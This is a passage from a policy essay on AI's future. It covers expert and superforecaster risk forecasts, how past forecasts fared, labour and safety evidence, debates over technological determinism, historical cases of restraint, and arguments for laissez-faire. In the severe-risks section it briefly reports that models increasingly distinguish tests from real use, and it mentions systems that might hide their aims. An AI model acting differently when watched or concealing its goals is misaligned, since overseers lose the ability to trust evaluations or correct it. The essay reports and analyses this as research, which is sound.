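The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, now surveys a standing panel roughly once a month. The panel includes 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who did unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so here too the median forecast summarizes a divided group.

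In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But both groups of forecasters also thought a serious accident or attack more likely than not. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

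For many questions, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the risk survey with a later one on benefits, the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

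| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

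In these forecasts, faster AI progress brings more good and bad outcomes. The experts also expected economic growth in rich countries to rise from about 2% a year to 5% by 2050 if progress is rapid. They expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI advances.

The panel's forecasts of catastrophe include the effect of whatever the forecasters expect governments and companies to do to prevent it, so they don't estimate what would happen without intervention. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some forecasters gave low estimates of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. Advocates of laissez-faire who cite the low figures are therefore relying partly on deliberate shaping by others. The panel's definition of catastrophe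 also excludes disempowerment in which nobody dies.

When the survey specified no scenario, the experts gave such a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages have no data behind them and make guesses look authoritative. She is right that nobody arrives at them by counting past cases. A superforecaster's judgement deserves some weight on questions like those the forecaster has got right before, but extinction doesn't resemble any of them.

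The institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these two questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then answer 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

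The institute corrected its text but defended the design, arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, adds that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who start from such a generous baseline may give faster forecasts than they otherwise would.

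### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His guess was higher than most from a panel of forecasters, but AI had passed it by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record in forecasting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most.

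The forecasts were furthest off in mathematical research. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The experts on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

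Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar pattern in predictions made from 2019 onward. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

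Famous individuals, by contrast, have often expected too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and counts four of the five settled ones as failures, including the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site chooses attention-grabbing predictions. Todd views AI company leaders more favorably, finding that what they promised within six months usually came true within six to 18 months.

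All these forecasts cover a few years at most, while the arguments about whether AI will turn out well concern decades. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have judged that experts are poor at predicting the long-run consequences of technologies. This should make both optimists and pessimists less sure of themselves. No group of forecasters has a record that justifies putting the chance of a good outcome as precisely as 98% or 2%. When forecasters underestimate AI's abilities, that doesn't favour either side, because a system that finds cures sooner may also become dangerous sooner.

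A poor forecasting record weakens the argument that AI can be left alone because all will be well, but regulators also have to predict what a rule will do, and may be just as wrong. This is a reason to prefer measures that would still be useful if the forecast behind them failed, and ones that governments can easily undo.

### Measured effects on work and safety

The clearest sign of harm to employment is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. After late 2022 their employment fell by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The study allows for shocks that hit whole firms, but it isn't an experiment, and technology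 companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both findings could be true, because even severe losses among new entrants can have little effect on the average.

Studies of how AI affects productivity have found both large gains and losses. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 14% on average. Novices improved by 34% and the most experienced agents hardly at all. METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI. They expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had. Coding tools have improved greatly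 since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

Anthis and colleagues cite an analysis of dozens of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people did better with AI than without it, but that teams of people and AI did worse on average than AI alone. This gives less reason to hope that people equipped with AI will keep pace with it. However, many of the experiments used narrow tasks, and a person who adds nothing to a narrow task may still be needed to decide which task to do.

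Driverless cars offer some of the best evidence of a benefit from AI. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, so the figure may not apply to snowy roads or to other firms' cars. Still, modest errors in the comparison could not explain a difference this large.

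Harms are harder to add up. In 2024 fraudsters used a faked video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model to carry out most of the steps in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. But nobody knows how much crime AI causes overall. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and those figures don't separate the frauds that used AI from the rest. Subtracting such harms from the benefits wouldn't give a meaningful total.

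### Evidence on severe risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the gravest dangers of AI. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because criminals and state-backed groups already use AI to carry them out. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Those results don't show that the models would help, and an attacker needs more than knowledge to make a weapon.

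The experts concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use. The report appeared in February, before the hacking-capable models of 2026, so it probably understates cyber risk.

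The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but those that wait for proof may act too late.

### What would separate the rival forecasts

In late 2025 two groups with opposite expectations about AI listed 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail in 2029 at chores such as booking a flight. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

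Both also supported some forms of shaping. They wanted governments to build up their own expertise on AI and to make leading developers disclose their safety measures.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That now looks wrong given the mathematical results of 2026, although mathematics is the easiest field for AI to make discoveries in.

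They disagree mainly about "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper. *AI 2027* gave median dates for its arrival between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accepted that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

Both sides predicted high benchmark scores, so those scores can't show who is right. The pace of research as AI takes over more of the work is a better test. A sharp speed-up once AI does nearly all of the work would favour *AI 2027*, while a stall at that point for lack of experiments or real-world data would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves.

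Employment is another test of the two views. Both sides expect that, for now, people whose tasks AI takes over will move to other tasks, so a fall in hiring in a few occupations fits either view. If displaced workers across many occupations could find no new tasks that AI didn't also do better, that would be strong evidence against the normal view. Todd estimates that events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, but most of that scenario's dramatic events come after AI has automated AI research, so a similar pace in the early stages is weak evidence for the rest.

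## Whether a society can change the course of a technology

If nothing anyone does can alter the course of AI, then pS equals pL and every programme of shaping is wasted. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops mainly by its own logic and that society has to follow. Dotson (2015) links this belief to permissionless innovation, the rule that anyone may try a new technology without prior approval and society deals with the harms afterwards. A person can favour laissez-faire without being a determinist, because they may think that governments are able to steer AI but would do it badly.

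### The argument that AI's course is fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

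Their first evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The technology writer Kelly (2010) had already argued from such coincidences that if history ran again, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. After more than 10,000 years without contact with Europe, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies, much as the Spanish did.

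Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain also failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and the United States gave up trying to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

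They expect AI to follow the same pattern. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, but a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If the same is true of nearly every job, AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that helps them, and countries that refuse it will fall far behind. The only real choice would then be whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

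Mechanize would profit from people believing this. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn tasks by trial and error, as AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them* describes, and the essay ends by advertising for software engineers. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* lists Google's Jeff Dean among the backers, though Dean also co-wrote the Cuéllar paper, which calls for deliberate shaping. A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. In the best-known reply, *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can steer AI towards helping workers, and he has a commercial motive too, because his company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build AI of that kind.

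### Where the argument goes too far

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, it would still have become cheap, because Héroult independently invented the same process. But nobody was trying to stop Héroult, so we can learn little from the case about what happens when all the likely inventors face the same law or share the same worry. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out technologies that nobody invented, including any that such laws or worries prevented.

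The evidence from isolated societies is mixed. Drago points out that Mesoamerican peoples knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, yet never built carts, even though the Maya made a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Wheeled transport came only with the Spanish. A determinist can say that it still came in the end, but a delay of several centuries would be more than enough for anyone who wants time to make AI safe.

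Limiting the claim to technologies with overwhelming advantages makes it more plausible but much harder to test. Whenever people forgo a technology, a determinist can reply that its advantage can't have been overwhelming. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, the same charge Barnett and colleagues make against Yudkowsky and Soares. For example, Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, but discount it because it would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an edge. They may be right, but to make the theory testable they would have to specify beforehand how large and how quick an advantage must be.

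Kulveit objects that the argument also assumes humanity will stay as disunited as it is now. Groups can get better at acting together, and a civilisation that could agree on goals and act on them could choose among technologies. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people whose work would make human labour worthless. His objection is a good reason not to assume that coordination will always fail because it has failed before, but it isn't evidence that coordination will improve soon enough.

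Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote a paper in 2015 on when technological determinism holds. Ten years later, he told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study an invention up close see people arguing and choosing, while those who study whole centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen. He thinks both are right at their own scale, and that military and economic competition explains the long trends. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage. Then the group has to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

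Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers brought gun-making under central control and, he says, paid gunsmiths not to make guns. The policy lasted about 200 years, protected by the sea until foreign ships became too powerful. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon and a demand for trade, and within decades Japan had industrialised.

Determinism is strong when rivals compete hard, and weak when distance, a large lead or an enforceable agreement protects those who hold back. AI companies and great powers do compete hard, so restraint by one of them alone probably changes little, but Dafoe's theory gives much less reason to think that joint restraint would fail. A company convinced that its rivals will build something anyway also has little reason to hold back, and if enough companies think this way, they will make it true.

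### Arrival, timing, form and control

Changing the course of a technology could mean changing whether it arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, or who controls it. Barnett and colleagues argue mostly about whether it arrives, and their case is much weaker on the other questions.

Permanently abandoning a technology is the hardest change to achieve, though it has happened. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes promising technologies that people delayed or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but many need more study. Some may be technologies that didn't work well enough, which wouldn't be evidence of restraint. Public dislike alone does little. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* cites past alarm over writing, newspapers and radio, all of which spread anyway,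 but most of those critics had no treaty or regulator behind them.

Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying automation may be possible, and their advice to hasten it makes sense only if people can change its timing. Dafoe thinks there is a window for each breakthrough in AI. Nobody could make neural networks work until computing power became cheap, and once any PhD student could afford to experiment, somebody was bound to succeed. Shifts of a few years within that window could still matter if people use them to get protective technologies ready first, a strategy usually called differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car.

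Dafoe also explains why changing a technology's course is hard. A person has to find two workable paths, predict where each one leads, and then do something the market wouldn't have done anyway. For example, safety-minded researchers developed the technique of training AI on human ratings of its answers, which became central to commercial chatbots. Dafoe suggests that companies might have developed it anyway, perhaps two years later, because an assistant that ignores its users is a bad product. Safety researchers therefore make the most difference by working on problems that won't hurt sales until it is too late, such as a system that hides its aims.

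Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still too expensive to compete, and costs fell as production grew. He wants investors to do the same for AI that helps workers. Dafoe is more doubtful about such stories because he thinks a technology often wins by working better rather than by starting early. Whether Drago's approach would work for AI depends largely on how far AI that helps workers lags behind AI that replaces them. A small gap could close with practice, as it did for solar panels. If robot cleaners really are a thousand times easier to scale than AI that helps workers, a subsidy would have to be enormous and permanent.

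**Who controls it.** On the question of control, the determinists' own examples count against them. The telephone may have been inevitable in 1876, but Bell's ownership of the patent was not, and it depended partly on the order in which clerks recorded the filings. Nuclear weapons did spread, but only nine countries have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. In *Human agency at stake*, a writer using the name senyakk accepts that automation is coming and argues that people can still decide how fast, where and for whose benefit. The question of control is large enough to justify a policy debate on its own. Drago quotes Barnett's early 2025 estimate of a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Barnett expects people to live on other income, such as investments and welfare payments, so even on his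 view living standards would depend almost entirely on who owns the machines and what those owners owe to everyone else.

### Four cases of restraint

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger, while the riskiest experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded, then loosened them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause lasted less than a year and probably delayed medical progress very little, but it changed how biologists did the work.

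Refrigerators had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Countries have kept to the agreement for almost four decades, apart from some illegal production in China that scientists traced by measuring the atmosphere. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, which helped a great deal.

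Cloning a person began to look feasible in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else, and almost thirty years later there is no confirmed case. People found the idea repugnant, and it was dangerous, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. The United States never passed a national ban, which suggests that professional norms and weak demand did much to prevent it.

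Nuclear power is the case where restraint has led to the greatest losses. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules multiplied the cost of building an American plant by ten, though bad project management makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to the rules. Builders also got little practice because few new plants were built, so costs didn't fall as they had for other technologies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss to the countries that held back at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. France built many reactors while Italy built few, so opposition slowed the technology and changed where it spread but didn't end it.

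| Technology | Cost of entry | Visibility | Profit from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low: a good university laboratory | Low, but few groups had the skill and most published | Small at first, large within a decade |
| CFCs | High: a chemical plant | High: few producers, and the gases show up in the air | Modest, because substitutes also sold |
| Human cloning | Moderate: a specialist clinic and many donated eggs | Low until someone announces a birth | Small and slow |
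| Nuclear power | Very high: billions of dollars per plant | Very high | Large for society, less so for the plant's owner |
| Advanced AI | Very high to lead, low to run a published model | Data centres are easy to see, but their purpose is not | Very large, and developers keep much of it |

AI differs most from the other technologies in how much its developers can profit from it. AI Impacts doubts that people in its cases were always resisting a strong incentive, because so much of the benefit would have gone to the public. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power saves lives, but an electricity company can't charge for it. AI developers can sell their products, and Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023.

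The high cost of leading AI systems makes restraint easier, since a treaty or regulator would have only a few companies to watch. But AI training is harder to spot than the construction of a reactor, because a data centre training an AI system can look much like one updating a search engine. And once a developer publishes a model, entry becomes much cheaper for everyone else. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because copying needs less skill and the benefits are already plain.

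Norms among scientists may also slow a technology, though it may be late to use them to slow AI. For decades climate scientists treated research on geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, as close to taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI research is much further along than geoengineering research was, and many people have already built careers in it.

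Restraining AI as much as nuclear power was restrained might also not be enough. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, as AI Impacts notes, slowing most developers wouldn't be sufficient. Cases like nuclear power are more reassuring for someone who worries mainly about job losses or fraud, because even partial restraint reduces those harms.

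### Acting early or acting late

Even if a society can change a technology's course, it still has to decide when to try. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. For example, planners spread American cities out to suit the car, and it is now very hard to give them dense centres where people can walk.

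The cases of restraint show that acting at the wrong time isn't always ruinous. An early mistake does little harm if people can reverse it. The biologists at Asilomar acted early and overestimated the danger, but their precautions were easy to relax. Late action can still work if there is something to switch to. Governments acted on CFCs more than half a century after chemists had developed them as refrigerants, and still succeeded, because people could switch to substitutes without giving up refrigerators or changing how they lived.

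A company can, within an afternoon, alter or withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. A hospital or ministry that has dismissed staff and replaced them with AI may be unable to switch the AI off, even if everyone agrees that it performs badly. Drago sets a deadline for his own proposal because ordinary people can pay for AI that helps them only while they still earn money.

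Waiting for an accident to settle matters is also a problem, because people draw crude lessons from accidents. Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end. A society that puts off all thought about AI until something terrible happens may panic and pass rules that are too broad and hard to repeal.

Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable. For AI, this suggests acting early where a mistake would be permanent, for instance before publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and waiting longer where a company can fix it with an update. It also favours early spending on alternatives and trained staff, because a government without them will find it much harder to act late, even when the evidence is clear.

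## The case for laissez-faire

A society that can change the course of a technology may still change it for the worse. Defenders of laissez-faire generally admit that markets make mistakes, but they argue that governments make larger ones and take longer to correct them. Like Ball and Cowen, they expect pS − pL to be small and C, the cost of shaping, to be large.

### A presumption of liberty and a duty to accelerate

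Most of these defenders hold a presumption of liberty, which means that people may build and sell a technology unless someone shows good reason to stop them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the law to treat AI as innocent until proven guilty. This presumption only determines who has to make the case, so someone can hold it and still expect some AI systems to be dangerous.

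Andreessen makes a much stronger claim in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), writing that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths. He calls deaths that an unbuilt AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement with a similar outlook, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders believe that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and AI continue this process, and that people should speed it up. Andreessen's manifesto lists Beff Jezos and Nick Land among its "patron saints".

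The duty to accelerate AI follows only if haste causes fewer deaths than delay, and the manifesto counts only the deaths from delay. The appeal to physics doesn't establish the duty either, because a natural tendency creates no obligation. Infections also spread by natural laws, and nobody has a duty to help them spread. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the best argument for liberty, which is that nobody knows enough to direct AI. If that is true, nobody knows that faster is always better, and investors who decide to go slower may be right.

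The think tanks that lobby for a light touch hold the milder view. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that Congress should pass light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Many new members want heavier rules, but those would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono had written earlier in the year that a light touch means some regulation without rigid rules. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty holds back important work.

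Cato also wants one federal law to override the states' AI rules. Its argument, which Londono (2026) made in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, is that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A federal override is not strict laissez-faire, and it would end the state experiments that Ball and Cowen value. A company that sells in all fifty states has good reason to prefer one rule, but if that rule is bad, no state will have a better one to copy.

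### What no planner can know

A fundamental argument for leaving a technology alone comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an attack on central planning of whole economies. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boats are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be free. Much of this knowledge is out of date within days, and the people who have it couldn't write it all down for a planner even if they wanted to.

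Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it or switch to another metal, without needing to know why tin has become scarce.

A general-purpose technology is even harder to plan, because nobody has yet discovered most of its uses. For example, companies designed graphics chips for video games, and players who wanted better games paid for years of improvements. Researchers then found that the same chips were very good at training neural networks. A planner in 1999 who wanted to bring about modern AI is unlikely to have started by subsidising video games.

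The American government's early purchases of computer chips fit Hayek's account fairly well, although they look like a counterexample. Officials, like any customer, knew what they needed for their own missiles and spacecraft, and they didn't have to predict what everyone else would do with chips.

Hayek's argument is much stronger against a government that tries to choose the best uses of AI than against one that forbids a few of the worst. Officials can ban the sale of a system that designs plagues without knowing how hospitals should use AI. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself allowed the state to prohibit poisonous substances and limit working hours, and he complained about liberals who treated laissez-faire as a fixed rule.

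His followers can answer that even a prohibition requires knowledge. A rule against dangerous biology models has to specify which ones are dangerous, and the abilities that help design a virus also help design a vaccine. This is a good reason to write narrow rules and consult people who know the field, but not to have no rules.

A more recent objection is that AI could do what Hayek's planner couldn't, by processing more information than any ministry ever has. More computing power might reduce the planner's problem, but it's hard to see how it would remove it. Much of the knowledge Hayek described comes into existence only when people face a real choice and have to pay for what they choose. The economy would also become more complicated as companies adopted AI, so the planner's task would grow along with its abilities.

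### Trial and error, with the courts to follow

If nobody can identify the good uses of AI in advance, people have to find them by trying things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued for this for decades under the name "permissionless innovation", and applies it to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He contrasts it with the precautionary principle. The classic statement of that principle, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect.

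Thierer argues that engineers learn by releasing imperfect products. A company sees what breaks, improves the design and lowers the cost. More people then buy the product, which reveals more faults. A rule that blocks the first version prevents this learning. Such rules can also miss real dangers, because officials can only guard against harms that somebody has imagined. The people harmed by a delay are hard to see. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to American regulators' slow approval of one ulcer drug in the 1980s.

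Permissionless innovation relies on existing laws instead of prior approval. People can sue, alone or in class actions, over defective products, broken contracts and negligence. Agencies can recall products and punish deceptive business practices. Customers can leave, and insurers can charge careless companies more. These all work after the event, based on the facts of a real case, whereas regulations written in advance tend to stay unchanged. Thierer's Technology Liberation Front essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

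The courts can do this job only if victims can find out who harmed them and prove it. That is feasible when a driverless car hits someone, but much harder when a model invents a rumour that thousands of accounts then spread. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation* relies on the courts, but it also proposes to expand intermediaries' immunity from liability for what third parties do with their services, which would make the courts' job harder. The third party would remain liable, but may be anonymous or have no money.

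Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A developer that cares only about profit will spend at most a hundredth of what the risk justifies. Governments could require it to carry insurance, but unless that requirement covered every dangerous business, it would be a rule aimed at AI.

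The defenders of trial and error have the stronger argument about ordinary faults. Most AI products fail in small ways that their makers can fix within days, and no agency could list those failures in advance.

### Regulators and the firms they regulate

Even a regulator with perfect knowledge might not use it for the public's benefit. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A rule that raises air fares by a few dollars is worth millions to each airline, so airlines hire lobbyists, while each passenger loses too little to fight it. Stigler noted that the board regulating American aviation had not let a single new major airline start up since the board was created in 1938.

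The same mechanism can keep a policy in place long after experts have discredited it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of farm subsidies. Economists have long known that these are wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group.

Rules can also protect large companies without any lobbying. Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, since a company needs the same lawyers and paperwork however much it sells. If an AI law costs each developer $1 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $5 million spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 billion spends 0.001%. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, makes this point about American privacy laws and adds that courts are at less risk of capture than agencies. Thierer says in an R Street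 Institute interview, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, that many people have described AI companies as seeking a "regulatory moat".

Regulatory capture is a real danger, but industries can capture a legislature to block rules as well as to obtain them. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has as much reason to lobby against a safety law as an established airline had to lobby for licensing. Stigler's theory therefore gives outsiders as much reason to distrust AI companies when they oppose a rule as when they support one. The concern is strongest for licences, which let officials decide who may compete. It is weaker for a duty to publish test results, because an established company gains little from that duty if newcomers can run the same tests cheaply.

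Many laws exempt small companies to spare them the burden, but a company may then try to stay small to keep the exemption.

### What rules have cost innovation

Supporters of permissionless innovation usually start with the internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", which said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. American companies went on to dominate the internet, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* gives much of the credit to this light regulation, which kept the fixed costs of starting a company low.

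The growth of the American internet industry is a single case with no proper comparison. The United States also had plentiful venture capital, leading universities and a huge market with one main language. The European Union gave websites a fairly similar protection in 2000 and didn't produce a company like Google. The US government also shaped the internet deliberately at the start, by paying for its early development before leaving its commercial use alone. Section 230 was itself a special law for a new technology. The case does show that a government can hold back on rules and see an industry flourish. It applies best to small AI products, whose failures, like those of websites in 1997, mostly hurt few people.

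The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third from 2.8 million in late 2017, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47%.

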